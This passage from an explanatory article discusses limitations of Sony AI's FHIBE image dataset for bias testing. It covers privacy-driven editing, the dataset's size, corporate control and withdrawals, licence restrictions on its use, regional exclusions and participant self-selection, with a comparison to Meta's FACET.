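Photographing real doctors at work would be more realistic, but FHIBE's privacy rules would require removing many of the details that make a hospital recognizable. Sony paints over access badges, medical records, prescriptions, lit screens and writing on whiteboards. A picture of a doctor with a patient would need signed consent from both, and Sony excludes adults whose illness or disability might leave them unable to protect themselves. Healthy volunteers could play the patients, but the pictures would then be partly staged again.

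### Size, ownership and missing people

FHIBE is small for a dataset with so many labels. Its 10,318 pictures also provide less information than 10,318 independent ones would, because each person appears about five times. Xiang and colleagues accept that collecting pictures this way is expensive and say that nobody yet knows how to do it on the scale that training requires. They respond to critics of the dataset's size by saying that FHIBE records far more about each picture than larger sets do. That detail helps to explain a gap once a tester has found one, but it does not supply pictures for combinations of labels that have none.

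Another objection is that a company controls the dataset. Sony AI paid for FHIBE, owns it, hosts it and records who downloads it and why. It needs those records to tell users about withdrawals. Users must delete old versions after a withdrawal, so a second tester may not be able to repeat an earlier test exactly, but replacing the withdrawn pictures at least keeps the dataset from shrinking as Conceptual Captions has. Meta's arrangement for FACET is simpler. It plans no updates but removes objectionable pictures if users report them.

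Both companies forbid training on their pictures, which helps stop models from memorising the tests. Sony makes an exception for tools that detect or reduce bias. It also forbids using FHIBE to predict people's gender or race, or to evaluate tools for law enforcement and certain high-risk uses in work, education and immigration.

These rules protect participants from uses they might object to, but they block tests in some of the areas where bias does the most harm. They are also hard to interpret. For example, Xiang and colleagues had CLIP choose between gendered descriptions of people, and an outside tester repeating this would have to decide whether it counts as predicting gender.

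Sony excluded residents of mainland China, of countries under US sanctions, and of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington. Sony does not explain in the datasheet why it chose those states, but their privacy laws are a likely reason. The English test excluded others. Only 4.4% of the pictures come from Europe and 6% from North America, so FHIBE is a weak basis for claims about how a model treats people in those regions.

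Some people will have decided not to take part. Those at the greatest risk from being identified have the most reason to stay out of a public dataset, however well it pays. Hutiri and Hoag warn that publishing someone's pronouns could expose them to discrimination in some countries. Participants could decline to give theirs. In Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE*, project lead Alice Xiang describes AI ethics as "balancing competing priorities", including privacy and diversity. The same article argues that without a dataset like FHIBE, some developers had stopped checking for bias.
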